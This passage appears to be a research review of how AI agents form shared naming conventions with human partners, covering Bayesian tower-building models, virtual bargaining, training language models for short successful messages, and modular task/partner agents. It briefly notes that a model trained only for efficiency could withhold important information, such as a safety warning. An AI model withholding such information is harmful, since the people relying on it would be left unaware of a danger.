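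Inference also explains why partners shorten their descriptions. Psychologists have suggested that partners come to speak alike through priming, in which hearing a word makes a person more likely to use it, but priming could just as easily lead both partners to repeat the same long description. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions when they learned that a silent listener was succeeding, and kept them long when they learned that the listener was making errors. Those speakers had no words from a partner to copy, and neither did the block-tower Instructors.

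The full model adds a second layer that represents what partners in general tend to mean, so the agent can apply what it learns from one person to the next.

### Adding gestures

Maeda and colleagues gave their agents 17 symbols, which stand for three kinds of block, nine positions and five chunks. Three of the chunks are the towers from the laboratory study, and two are parts of towers. The agents agree in advance on the words for blocks and positions, but have to work out which of five arbitrary names goes with which chunk. There are 120 possible ways to match names to chunks, called lexicons, and all start out equally likely.

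The model lets the Instructor introduce names safely. When the Builder gets a tower right, the Instructor may propose a shorter program for the same tower that uses a chunk, and send a second message with the chunk's name. Both agents then update their beliefs about the lexicon. Human Instructors did something similar in the first round.

The cost of speech depends on the number of words. "Place a red block" has a cost of 0.4, a full description of a position 0.6 or 0.7, and "here" 0.1. The researchers set the cost of a gesture by hand at 0.6. An Instructor can say "on the top left of the grid" for 0.7, say "here" and point for the same total, or describe the place and point for 1.3. Two further weights set how much each Instructor minds talking and gesturing.

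Under strict rules of truth, no one would both describe and point, at a combined cost of 1.3, because a clear description would already rule out every other position and pointing would add no information. Human Instructors often did both, so Maeda and colleagues adopted a proposal by Judith Degen and colleagues to give words and gestures soft truth values. A word or gesture that fits gets a value somewhat below 1, and one that doesn't fit gets a value somewhat above 0. In their main fit, the values for a true description and a true gesture were 0.87 and 0.62. In a simplified case with only two possible positions, the description alone would leave the Builder 87% sure, and adding the gesture would raise this to 92%. Whether that increase justifies the gesture's cost of 0.6 depends on the Instructor.

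Soft values also slow learning, which protects the agent from a single misunderstanding. Each name means the C in 24 of the 120 lexicons, so the chance that it does starts at 20%. With strict truth values, one success would raise this to 100%. With a soft value of 0.87 and a simplified form of the update, one success raises it to 63% and a second to 92%. The Instructor in the earlier example, who needed a 37% chance, would switch to the name after one success.

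The model does not cover how people learn gestures. Its agents are built to interpret pointing at the top left as meaning the top left, and when a description is clear, they treat the gesture as meaning the same thing. The gesture for a whole tower is another arbitrary symbol paired with the tower's name, whereas the human Instructors had to invent these gestures. In real speech, a gesture may also come early or late, or not quite match the words. Maeda and colleagues warn that a Builder who reasons about the Instructor's intentions could then draw the wrong conclusion, and they describe learning gestures for chunks as an open challenge.

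### What the two simulations tested

In the first simulation, Maeda and colleagues tested whether the agents would come to use chunks. They set the weights by hand, put no penalty on gestures, and tried three weights for the penalty on speech. They ran 100 simulations and recorded the length of the Instructor's programs. A program of length 6 used no chunks, and one of length 2 consisted of a tower name and a position. Programs became shorter over the four rounds at all three weights, as the human instructions had.

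The researchers did not fit this simulation to the human data, so the decline is a prediction, though not a demanding one. They supplied the chunks and, for each tower, a list of programs that the Instructor worked through from top to bottom. The agents had to agree on names and decide when to use them, but they did not have to discover that three or four blocks could form a unit. The towers also kept the same position and orientation throughout, while in the laboratory both changed every time. The model's vocabulary has no symbol for which way a tower faces, so it could not represent the problem of the rotated L that some people called a "J". McCarthy and colleagues' library learner could supply the chunks, but its bias toward corners would carry over.

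The second simulation covered the Instructors whose ways of describing block positions drifted apart, towards either words alone (Prefer U) or vague words with a gesture (Prefer H). Maeda and colleagues fitted the weights on speech and gesture to the proportions of redundant, complementary and language-only instructions, once for the first round and once for each group in the last round. The table gives the fitted weights and the weighted costs, calculated from them, of two ways to convey "top left".

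| | First round | Prefer U, last round | Prefer H, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on speech | 20.25 | 6.17 | 21.01 |
| Weight on gesture | 9.23 | 10.15 | 3.09 |
| Cost of a full description alone | 14.2 | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Cost of "here" with pointing | 7.6 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The two groups ended with opposite preferences. The researchers set the model's weights using the proportions in the human data, and 200 simulations with each set of weights closely matched those same proportions. A close match was very likely because the researchers could adjust two weights for each group in the last round, and only two of the three proportions can vary independently, since they add up to 100%. The coders had labelled only the first and last rounds, so the model couldn't be checked against the middle rounds. A stronger test would fit the weights to an Instructor's first two rounds and predict the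 last two.

The researchers suggested that Instructors in the Prefer U group stopped gesturing either because their arms were tired or because they had grown familiar with the grid and found it easier to describe. The fitted weights favor the second explanation. The weight on speech fell by about 70%, while the weight on gesture rose by only 10%, and tired arms should have raised it much more. This evidence is weak because the researchers fitted the first round only once, with four adjustable values for two independent proportions, so other combinations might have fitted about as well. They also kept two of those values fixed for the last round.

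If the model is roughly right, an agent could learn a partner's weights the same way it learns their words. A partner who keeps saying "here" and pointing probably finds talking more of an effort, so the agent should watch their hands closely. Maeda and colleagues also suggest using eye tracking to estimate how much a Builder relies on gestures, which would show whether the agent's own gestures are useful.

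### Partners with no history

All of these agents start with no meaning for a new name and learn one by trying the name out. But people can often agree on the meaning of a signal the first time they see it. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, explains this by what he and his colleagues call virtual bargaining. Each person works out what the two of them would have agreed if they could have discussed it beforehand, and then acts on that.

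His main example is an experiment by Jennifer Misyak and colleagues. Two players see three boxes, each hiding either a banana, which wins points for both, or a scorpion, which loses many points for both. The sender knows what is in the boxes and can place one token on a box. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. When both know that there is one banana, the natural move is to put the token on it. When both know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically mark the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. The token's meaning reverses even though the players had no shared history to draw on, since the experimenters paired them anonymously and at random on every trial.

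The players also took account of what they both knew. Senders marked the scorpion much less often when they knew that there were two bananas but also knew that the receiver was unaware of this. When both players knew that the receiver could open only one box, senders typically went back to marking a banana. A fixed rule such as "the token means avoid" would fail in several of these cases, but players can find the right answer in all of them by asking what they would have agreed.

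The same reasoning could give a tower-building agent a better starting point than 120 equally likely lexicons, because two people who could talk beforehand would surely agree on "the C". It might also explain why people rarely named corners. Three names for three towers would have covered every scene, and partners planning ahead would have had little reason to add more. Chater does not discuss assembly, so this is only a guess. Researchers could test it by asking people which names they would agree on before a task and comparing the answers with the names pairs use during it.

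Virtual bargaining also takes past interactions into account. Chater compares it to case law, with each agreement setting a precedent for later ones. In charades, players can reuse a gesture that worked for King Kong, in a simpler form, for another film monster. An agent could therefore use virtual bargaining for the first encounter and Bayesian updating after that.

Virtual bargaining works only if both partners imagine the same bargain, which requires them to reason from shared knowledge. A robot with a force sensor might name a tower "the heavy one", but a partner who has never lifted it would not think of that name. Chater argues that people can assume a great deal of common knowledge because they have similar minds and upbringings, whereas an AI system would have to learn that knowledge or have it built in. A team has programmed virtual bargaining for the banana game, but he thinks the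 general problem may be as hard as understanding human intelligence. He concluded in 2023 that genuinely social robots were very far off. A robot that only had to agree on names for towers would need much less common knowledge.

### When there are too many lexicons

Listing every lexicon works for five chunks, but it would soon become impossible for anything like furniture. Ten chunks and ten names give about 3.6 million lexicons, and 15 of each give about 1.3 trillion. These figures assume that each chunk has exactly one name, but people called the TREE tower both "T" and "cross". If a chunk can have more than one name, the number of lexicons for five names and five chunks rises from 120 to 3,125.

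An agent could save work by keeping a separate probability for each pairing of a name and a chunk. Ten names and ten chunks would then need only 100 numbers. But the agent could no longer infer that if "zig" means the first tower, "zag" probably means the second.

Chater replies more generally that the number of possible mappings may not matter if both partners search them in the same order. For example, they don't need to consider a lexicon in which "C" means the L-shaped tower if neither would think of it. This helps only if the agent and its partner find the same meanings natural.

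Maeda and colleagues suggest that larger vocabularies may require a language model to approximate the reasoning. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing should already treat "C" as a likely name for a C-shaped tower, and it can propose a few plausible meanings without listing the rest. It is less certain whether the model would also reason well about a partner's intentions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), a paper on following instructions over repeated interaction, cites some studies that found this ability in language models and others that found it missing when models were given no examples. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

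Relying entirely on a language model would also lose some of the original plan's appeal. A designer can look up the probability the Bayesian agent assigns to "bracket" meaning the C, but a language model keeps no table of such probabilities. Combining the two might work better. *TRACE* describes a system that retrieves candidate referents for a description, and suggests that a Rational Speech Act model could then choose among them. In a tower-building agent, a language model could similarly propose four or five meanings for a new name, and the Bayesian part could track how well each one fits what the partner does.

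## The view that agents should be trained for short, successful messages

An agent may form conventions without keeping a list of what its partner might mean. On this view, designers train an already fluent language model to make itself understood in few words. The model reads the record of the joint work each time it speaks, and training changes how it uses that record. If "the C" worked last time, the trained model is more likely to say "the C" again without mentioning the blocks.

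The best argument for this approach is that it can handle large vocabularies. Listing every possible lexicon soon becomes impossible, and someone must first write down the names and chunks, but a language model can use any word it knows from the start. Its designers only need to measure whether the partner did the right thing and how many words it took, which they can do in many kinds of work. Researchers have also tested this approach with people, whereas the simulated Instructors and Builders worked only with each other.

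### Early attempts

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, had an agent learn during the game. They started with a neural network that writes captions for photographs. After every trial, they made six small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the partner's phrase more likely as a caption for the right picture and less likely for the other three. Another part of the training kept the network's captions for unrelated pictures close to what they had been. Accuracy on other sets of pictures fell by 2% with this part and by 10% without it.

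The researchers then asked 57 people to describe photographs that the network was bad at telling apart. The network's accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six rounds, where chance was 25%. Without the adjustments, the same network stayed just above chance on the same descriptions. In a second experiment, the network described pictures to 53 people, and its captions became much shorter while the listeners stayed accurate.

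In simulations, penalising long captions only cut words off the end, so that "a couple of zebra standing next to trees" eventually became "a couple". To get names such as "zebra", the researchers had to use a grammar parser to pick out the noun phrases in each successful caption and train the network on those as well. They describe the method as inferring the partner's language. In this it partly resembles the Bayesian agents, but it stores what it learns in the network's weights instead of a list of probabilities.

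Later models can keep a whole game in their input, so they could in principle adapt without changing their weights. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested whether five models did so: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, IDEFICS and LLaVA. Each model described four similar photographs to a GPT-4 listener over six rounds. None shortened its descriptions without being told to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated themselves.

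When Hua and Artzi told the models to make their messages progressively shorter, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did so but kept changing their words. These three models' descriptions became both short and stable only when they were also told to reuse words from earlier messages. That instruction was specific to the game, and a designer could not write one for every task. Newer models may still have this problem, since *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) finds that model agents write new full descriptions instead of shortening their old ones.

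### Measuring whether words stay the same

Hua and Artzi needed a way to tell a speaker who trims a description from one who replaces it with a different short one. Their measure, the word novelty rate, compares each description with the previous description of the same item:

word novelty rate = (words added + words replaced) / (length of the previous description)

The count leaves out most function words, such as "the", and dropping a word adds nothing to the score. A speaker who goes from "the dirty truck by the bridge" to "dirty truck" scores 0. In one of the human games, a person called a photograph "dirty truck" in each of the last three rounds, which also scores 0. GPT-4, instructed to shorten its messages, called the same photograph "bridge construction", then "overpass work", then "concrete mixer". Each change scores 1 because it replaces both words.

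A speaker who is forming a convention should introduce few new words while their messages get shorter. A low rate of new words alone doesn't show that a convention has formed. IDEFICS and LLaVA had very low rates because they repeated long descriptions word for word.

### Learning from television scripts

Hua and Artzi suggested that the models had no reason to save effort because they don't experience communicating as effortful. One remedy is to train them on examples of people saving effort. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, found such examples in 2,000 television scripts. They used software to detect phrases that refer to the same thing, and looked for cases where a later phrase was shorter than the first.

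Hua and colleagues turned these cases into preference pairs, each with a better and a worse way to continue the same conversation. Suppose a character first mentions "the blue car your brother bought from the dentist" and later calls it "the dentist's car". In 11,106 pairs, the conversation has reached the later mention, and the short phrase is the better continuation than the long one repeated. In another 10,135, it has reached only the first mention, and the long phrase is better, so that the model doesn't use a short name before its partner could know what it means. Hua and colleagues also taught the models to produce a special marker before each repeated mention, and found in further tests that the marker helped.

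Researchers trained two small open models, Gemma and Llama, and tested them on a game that used words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four related household items, such as a dustpan, without using its name. Over six rounds, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 to 31.0 characters, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. The listener, another language model, also became more accurate. Without this training, the models did not become more efficient and often wrote longer messages as the game went on.

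People did better, ending at 17.3 characters. But Hua and colleagues calculated this figure after excluding the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions. They think these participants misread the instructions as requiring a new description each time. If some were instead just inconsistent speakers, the human figure is better than a typical partner would achieve.

The second test used 481 replies from conversations in which an assistant answers questions about a document. The models had to complete each reply at a point where the human assistant had shortened an earlier phrase, and GPT-4o judged only whose wording was more concise. The trained Gemma won 121 comparisons with the original Gemma and lost 45, and most of the rest were ties. It won 109 comparisons with the human assistants and lost 97. The test did not measure whether a person would have understood the phrases.

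The training barely changed the models' scores on a general ability test. Its main weakness, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models imitate people who were saving effort but do not themselves weigh effort against success. The examples also come from television dialogue, where characters rarely assemble furniture, so it is unclear how much the training would help in a workshop.

### Learning from simulated games

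Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model on the results of its own messages. Two copies of a model with 12 billion weights, Gemma 3, played repeated reference games with each other, one as speaker and the other as listener. Each game had four pictures and 20 trials, so each picture was the target five times. A trial went as follows:

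1. The speaker saw the pictures, the target and the record of earlier trials, and produced four different descriptions.
2. The listener saw the pictures and the same record, and guessed the target separately from each description.
3. The researchers found the shortest description that had led to a correct guess. They paired it with every description that was longer or had failed, always as the better of the two.
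4. They picked one of the four descriptions at random, added it and the listener's guess to the record, and moved on to the next trial.

Suppose the target is a tangram that looks like a kneeling person in a hat, and that another of the four figures also seems to kneel. The speaker might produce these descriptions:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "a person kneeling down with a triangle for a hat" | 10 | right |
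| "person kneeling, with a triangular hat" | 6 | right |
| "kneeling with a hat" | 4 | right |
| "kneeling person" | 2 | wrong |

The trial yields three pairs, and "kneeling with a hat" is preferred in each because it is the shortest successful description. Two pairs compare it with the ten-word and six-word descriptions, which also worked. The third compares it with "kneeling person", which is shorter but failed. The ten-word and six-word descriptions are not paired with each other, because neither is the shortest success.

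These comparisons never reward the speaker for using fewer words than in an earlier round. Messages can still get shorter over a game because the listener also sees the record. By the third round, the speaker may have called the other kneeling figure "the monk" several times, so "kneeling person" could now be enough to identify the target. It would then be the better description in every pair. The speaker therefore learns to use a phrase when the record makes its meaning clear, which is much of what a convention requires.

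Vaduguru and colleagues simulated 500 games with photographs and 400 with tangrams, then trained the speaker by preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of the better description in each pair relative to the worse one, while keeping the model fairly close to its original behaviour. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model adapts to a new partner only through the record of their game, so what it learns with one person can't interfere with what it does for another.

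Ranking the descriptions also avoids having to choose how much weight to give brevity, a choice that heavily affected the behaviour of the simulated Instructors in the tower experiments. Vaduguru and colleagues rank successful descriptions above unsuccessful ones and use length only to order the successful ones. But this ranking treats a lucky success like a reliable one. A vague description of one of four pictures will sometimes lead to the right guess by chance, and it then ranks above a clear description that is one word longer. That might be acceptable in a picture game, but an agent that tells someone where to cut a plank should use the clearer description.

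### Results with human listeners

Vaduguru and colleagues recruited 65 people for games with photographs and 60 for games with tangrams. Each person played one game with the trained speaker and one with a comparison model, using pictures that weren't in the trained speaker's training data. The table shows how the games with the trained speaker changed from beginning to end.

| | Photographs | Tangrams |
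|---|---|---|
| Length of messages | down 41% | down 29% |
| Listeners' success | up 15% or 16% | up 27% |
| Listeners' speed by the fourth repetition | 52% faster | 35% faster |

The paper reports a 15% rise in success for photographs in its abstract and a 16% rise in its main text, a negligible difference. The word novelty rate was low and fell during the games, so the speaker mostly kept its earlier words and dropped some of them. In one tangram game, for example, it dropped "with triangle tail" in later rounds without becoming less successful.

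Some of the gain in speed must come from practice, because listeners get to know the pictures. But in the last round, people responded significantly faster to the trained speaker than to the comparison models, which had given them just as much practice. Timing started when the description appeared, so part of this difference may be the time it takes to read a longer message, which still matters to a partner with work to do. With photographs, people showed no clear preference between the trained speaker and the model it was based on, but with tangrams they preferred the trained speaker.

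Vaduguru and colleagues also recorded games between two people. In the photograph games, 21 of 30 speakers settled on stable descriptions, and in the tangram games only 6 of 12 did. The other speakers kept changing their wording, and their listeners took longer to respond. These samples are small, but they suggest that a trained agent could be easier to follow than many human partners, at least for naming pictures.

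Vaduguru and colleagues used no examples of people shortening their descriptions, so the trained speaker didn't copy that behaviour from people. But the claim that the method needs no additional human data requires some qualification, because they trained the listener on captions that people had written for photographs. The original model also couldn't tell tangrams apart well enough to describe them, so they first trained its visual system on human descriptions of tangrams. A designer who wanted to use the method for machine parts might have to collect descriptions of those too.

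The tangram result also depended on letting the models choose words with some randomness. When they always chose the most likely next word, they repeated the same description of a tangram in every round. The photograph result didn't need this randomness, so it is the stronger of the two.

### Why both success and cost matter

The researchers also trained one speaker for success alone and another for brevity alone. The speaker trained for success alone was more accurate with people than the full version, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% over the game. The kneeling figure example shows why. If only success counts, the trial yields three pairs, and in each a successful description is preferred to "kneeling person", the shortest description. The ten-word description is treated the same as the four-word one. Training on many trials like this would not favor shorter messages and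 would somewhat favor longer ones.

If only brevity counts, the same trial yields six pairs, and "kneeling person" is preferred in all three of its pairs even though it failed. The speaker trained this way played only with model listeners. With photographs, its listener's accuracy fell almost to chance.

Vaduguru and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with a second model, Pixtral, using a model as the listener. Training for both success and cost again shortened the messages, but only by 13.4%, from 8.95 words to 7.74. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model, although its size may depend on the model.

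### From pictures to assembly

In these experiments, the trained model only speaks. A robot that builds would also have to understand its partner's short terms, and a model that speaks well may not understand well. Hua and Artzi found that GPT-4 and Claude eventually understood every human description when the pictures appeared once at the start. However, *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) reports that models perform worse than people in a matching task and sometimes don't improve over the rounds.

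Researchers could train one model as both speaker and listener. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) does this with simulated agents that invent a language. The speaker learns from success, while the listener learns to pick the right object and to imitate the speaker's word for it. Alternatively, the listener could keep an explicit record of agreed names. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes such a system. It needed 65% fewer utterances than people but interpreted a single expression correctly only 41.66% of the time, and a builder with that accuracy would need to ask many questions.

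Memory is another difficulty. A game of 20 trials fits easily into a model's input, but a kitchen assistant might work with the same cook for months. Vaduguru and colleagues point out that longer and more complex tasks may produce more history than a model can use effectively. The assistant would then need to choose which past events to keep, and this training doesn't teach it how.

The speaker in the picture games is also given the units it refers to, whereas an agent in assembly would have to find them itself. A designer could try the same training in assembly by having the speaker produce four sets of instructions for a tower and favouring the shortest set that a simulated Builder follows correctly. If the Builder correctly followed "the C, on the left", the training would favour that over a longer list of blocks. The agent might then learn to speak in chunks without an explicit library,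 but nobody has shown this.

The training rule would probably need to change first, because it scores each trial separately. In the laboratory study by Maeda and colleagues, Instructors usually described the blocks in the first round and then added the tower's name. If the Builder can place the blocks correctly without the name, a message that includes it scores worse under the rule because it is longer. Yet the name would save words over the whole session. Suppose an Instructor needs 20 words to describe the blocks and five more to introduce a name, then needs only four words in each of the next three rounds. The four rounds take 37 words with the name and 80 without it. This matters less with pictures, where the eventual name is usually part of the first description. For a shapeless tower with a nickname, the designer would have to score whole sessions instead of single messages.

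Training on real assembly would also be slow. The photograph games required 40,000 guesses from the listener. If a person took one minute to build each tower, the same number of attempts would take more than 660 hours. A designer would therefore need a simulated Builder that makes the mistakes a person would make, or the agent would learn terms that work only with the simulation. In *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2026) train a robot in a simulator based on human data to help people find objects at home. The robot learns when to speak and when to act, which an assembly robot would also need to learn. However, they aim to choose the best next action, not to develop shared terms.

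A wearable assistant could learn more from each attempt by tracking where its partner looks. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained a model to predict where people look as they hear each word of a description, then used its predictions to train a speaker. One of their methods rewards only the words up to the point where the predicted gaze first reaches the target. With human listeners, training on predicted gaze cut descriptions from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0 and raised success from 75.2% to as much as 80.0%. Speakers trained with listeners that didn't predict gaze reached up to 86% success, but used as many as 24.4 words. Each description was for a new picture, so the gaze-trained speakers learned to be brief without forming conventions. A headset with eye tracking could supply real gaze data during repeated work.

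The designer would also have to decide what counts as success. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to communicate as efficiently as possible could withhold important information, for example when recommending a product. In a kitchen, an assistant rewarded only for the finished sauce could learn to say "make the roux" without warning that the pan's handle is hot.

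## The view that agents should separate the task from the partner

On this view, designers should have an agent store what it has learned about the task separately from what it has learned about each partner, so that it can replace either one and keep the other. Suppose a robot has built towers with one person for a month. If it gets a new partner, it can still keep a tower standing, but it hasn't learned what the new partner calls a tower. If the original partner asks it to build shelves instead, it has to learn the new task but can already interpret how that person points and what they mean by "flip it".

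The main argument for separation is that people have little time to teach. Suppose ten people in a workshop each do the same ten jobs with a robot. If the robot learns every combination of person and job from scratch, it has 100 things to learn, compared with 20 if it can learn the people and the jobs separately. Separation also limits the damage from one partner's habits. If a builder calls a turned L "the J", the robot should change how it talks to that builder, but not how it builds the tower or what it says to anyone else. The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained works a little like this, since its general skill is in its weights and what it knows about a partner is in the record of their game. But its training doesn't teach it which parts of that record would still hold in a different job.

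### A module for the task and one for each partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues built the separation into a neural network in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021). They distinguish behaviour that the rules of a task require from behaviour that depends on a convention. In their simplest game, two players each pull one of several levers without consulting each other, and they score a point if both pull the same good lever. If only one lever is good, both players can work out what to do from the rules. If two are good, each player must also know which one the other will choose, which they can't work out from the rules.

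The network has one module for the task and another for each partner. The task module takes in the current situation and produces a probability for each action, along with a summary of the situation. The partner module takes in the summary and produces its own probabilities. The agent then multiplies the two:

chance of an action ∝ (task module's probability) × (partner module's probability)

Suppose there are four levers, and levers 2 and 4 are good. A trained task module might give each good lever a probability of 49% and each bad lever 1%. A module for a new partner has no information yet, so it might give every lever 25%. The agent then pulls a good lever 98% of the time but is as likely to pull 2 as 4. After a few rounds, the partner module might give lever 4 a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. The agent now pulls lever 4 about 87% of the time, although the partner module hasn't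 had to learn that levers 1 and 3 are bad.

The agent learns by trial and error with several partners, using the same task module for all of them. This alone doesn't guarantee a useful division of labour, because each partner module could learn the rules as well and leave the task module with nothing to do. Shih and colleagues therefore add a penalty, which sums the following gap over all the actions:

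| task module's probability − agent's average probability across its training partners |

If the agent should pull lever 2 with half of its partners and lever 4 with the other half, the penalty pushes the task module towards giving each lever a 50% probability. A weight, λ, sets the strength of the penalty.

When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps its task module, adds a new partner module and continues to train both. When the task changes, the researchers freeze the partner modules and retrain the task module with half of the old partners. They then test the agent on the new task with the other half.

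### Alice and Bob

The Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a block-placing game. Bob controls a red block and Alice a blue one, and they have to copy a picture of a two-by-two grid that only Bob can see. They take turns and can't talk, so Bob has to use his own block to show Alice where hers belongs. After many games, they have settled on a signal in which Bob first puts the red block in the same row as the blue block's intended place, but in the other column. If the blue block belongs at the top left, Bob starts at the top right. Alice passes, Bob moves the red block to its proper place in the bottom row, and Alice puts the blue block at the top left.

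If Carol replaces Alice, Bob still knows that the red block must go in its proper place, and he only has to learn how Carol interprets his first move. If Alice stays but the rules change, so that the red block must go on a square that is empty in the picture, Bob needs a new plan for his own block but can keep using the same signal for Alice's block.

Shih and colleagues tested a version in which a game lasted six turns and each correctly placed block earned 10 points. Their agent played Bob. They programmed some of its partners to match each possible first move by Bob to a different position for the blue block. There are 24 ways to do this, and the agent trained with only three such partners before playing with six others.

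### What the theory assumes

Shih and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the task module should learn the average of the agent's best responses across partners. If the agent always has a single best response to what a partner does, this average is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information about how those responses vary. It therefore gives the agent everything that experience with other partners can reveal about a stranger in that situation.

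The assumption of a single best response matters because different groups of partners can have the same average best response. If half of all partners require lever 2 and half require lever 4, the average is 50% for each lever. The average would be the same if the best response to every partner were to toss a coin between the two levers, but the agent should behave quite differently in the two cases.

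The wider model also assumes that new partners come from the same population as the training partners, and that a partner will act the same way in two tasks if the actions are worth the same in both. The agent must know which partner it is working with and which task they are doing. A kitchen robot could probably recognise the cook, but a robot in a busy warehouse might not always know who is speaking.

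For shared terms, the least realistic assumption seems to be that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. A builder who calls one tower "the C" will probably call another "the L", and an agent should expect this. The programmed partners in the block game also break the assumption. If Carol takes a first move to the top left to mean that the blue block belongs at the bottom right, no other first move can mean that. An agent that could use this constraint would learn her code faster.

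### Testing the separation

Shih and colleagues tested the agent on the lever game, the block game and a reduced version of the card game Hanabi. The lever game had four situations and eight levers, and the researchers varied how many situations had two good levers. They compared their agent with one that used a single network for all partners, one with separate modules but no penalty, and one that used a general method for learning to adapt quickly. The agent with the penalty generally did best with new partners. At λ = 0.5, its task module closely matched the correct averages in the lever game, and in the block game it came closer to them than the other methods did.

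The agent with the penalty also did better than the version without it when playing a changed task with old partners. However, the researchers had programmed those partners to keep their conventions wherever the relevant part of the task stayed the same. The test therefore shows that the agent can benefit when partners carry their conventions over, but not that people do so.

To find out whether people do, they recruited 23 pairs to play the lever game online from separate rooms. The partners saw each other's choices after each try but had no other contact. They played three situations five times each, then moved immediately to a second game with three new situations. In one of these, the good levers were 2 and 4, as in one of the earlier situations, and 22 of the 23 pairs matched on their first try. In another, levers 1 and 2 were good, a combination the pairs had not seen before, and only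 11 pairs matched. About that many would match if each person picked one of the two good levers at random.

The pairs had practised equally before both situations, so practice can't explain the difference. Four pairs had settled on lever 4 in the first game and all four pulled it again, so it wasn't simply that everyone had learned that lever 2 was the obvious choice. People therefore seem to carry a convention over when the choice looks the same, at least when the second task follows straight after the first. *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads* also reports that pairs formed simple conventions for a new coordination problem without communicating.

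No person played with the agent. The closest test used simulated partners built from choices people had made in the lever game, and the researchers' method again did best. It remains unclear how long a real partner would have to put up with the agent's mistakes while it trained a new module by trial and error.

### Why training with copies is not enough

Ad hoc teamwork is collaboration without prior coordination, as when an agent has to work with people it has never met. The easiest way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself. Agents trained this way work very well together but may be useless to any other partner. Researchers can see this problem by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play.

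In Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they have a limited number of hints to help each other play the cards in order. Shih and colleagues cite a team of agents that learned to use a hint about red or yellow cards to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. An agent from another training run might take the same hint as plain information about colour, or as a signal to discard a card. The two agents might then score badly together, even if each scores perfectly with copies of itself.

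A cross-play matrix records the score of every pair of agents. The invented example below is for three agents that make an object by welding or riveting.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent B | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Agent C | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. A and B both weld, so they can work together, while C rivets and fails with either of them. A designer who looked only at the diagonal would think all three agents cooperate well.

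Researchers in zero-shot coordination try to avoid the problem by training agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions. Suppose two strangers score points only if they choose the same lever out of five, and four of the levers are worth 10 points while the fifth is worth 9. If both choose at random among the four better levers, they match a quarter of the time and average 2.5 points. If both choose the fifth lever because it is the only one that stands out, they score 9 every time. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues published a method called Other-Play in 2020 that looks for strategies of this kind, which don't depend on how the agent labels otherwise identical options. Another method, Off-Belief Learning, suppresses secret codes that agents might develop to tell each other what they have seen.

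This is sensible with a stranger, and a robot could start by describing every block. But a robot that never moved on to conventions would keep describing blocks to a partner who had been saying "the C" for an hour. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (*ConventionPlay*, 2026) also object that people don't always choose the option that stands out, and often settle on conventions that come from their own circumstances and past interactions.

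### Agents that can lead as well as follow

Sriraman and colleagues take the opposite approach and train an agent to work with many conventions. They define a convention as a set of policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. Policies that implement the same convention score well together, and incompatible ones score badly. In the matrix above, A and B belong to one convention and C to another. A policy that can either weld or rivet, depending on its partner, belongs to both conventions.

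Designers can apply this definition to any task with a score, without specifying the conventions in advance. The researchers group agents that have similar rows in the cross-play matrix, although they choose the number of groups themselves. But the definition leaves out the expectations that Lewis thought essential. Two agents that happen to act compatibly share a convention in this sense, even if neither expects anything of the other. The definition also treats two names for a tower as the same convention if a partner responds equally well to both.

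The usual way to prepare an agent for unknown partners is to train a varied population, each member with one fixed convention, and then train a generalist to work with all of them. The generalist learns to follow because none of its training partners would change. If a capable partner begins with a poor method, the generalist adopts it and the pair keeps using it. Two followers can also each wait for the other to start. Sriraman and colleagues compare this with a new chef in a kitchen, who can fit in with how the others work or suggest a better division of the jobs.

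ConventionPlay adds a population of partners with limited flexibility, each able to follow at least two conventions but not all of them. The final agent trains with these partners as well as with the fixed ones. It can't tell at first which type of partner it has, so it learns to test each one. For example, it might start welding, the more valuable method, with a partner who seems about to rivet. Both gain if the partner switches to welding, and otherwise the agent rivets too.

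They tested the agent on three games. In one, two players had to choose matching actions over 20 trials. In another, they had to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, the players made an object by passing it back and forth and applying tools, with five possible methods, including welding and riveting. The table shows how much of the best available score the agent achieved when every convention had a different value. The comparison column gives the best result from any of seven other agents.

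| Game | Partners | Best comparison | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | fixed | 95% | 86% |
| Matching actions | flexible, trained | 64% | 81% |
| Matching actions | flexible, hand-coded | 49% | 51% |
| Meeting at a landmark | fixed | 88% | 97% |
| Meeting at a landmark | flexible, trained | 75% | 91% |
| Meeting at a landmark | flexible, hand-coded | 63% | 78% |
| Making an object | fixed | 61% | 63% |
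| Making an object | flexible, trained | 18% | 67% |
| Making an object | flexible, hand-coded | 29% | 68% |

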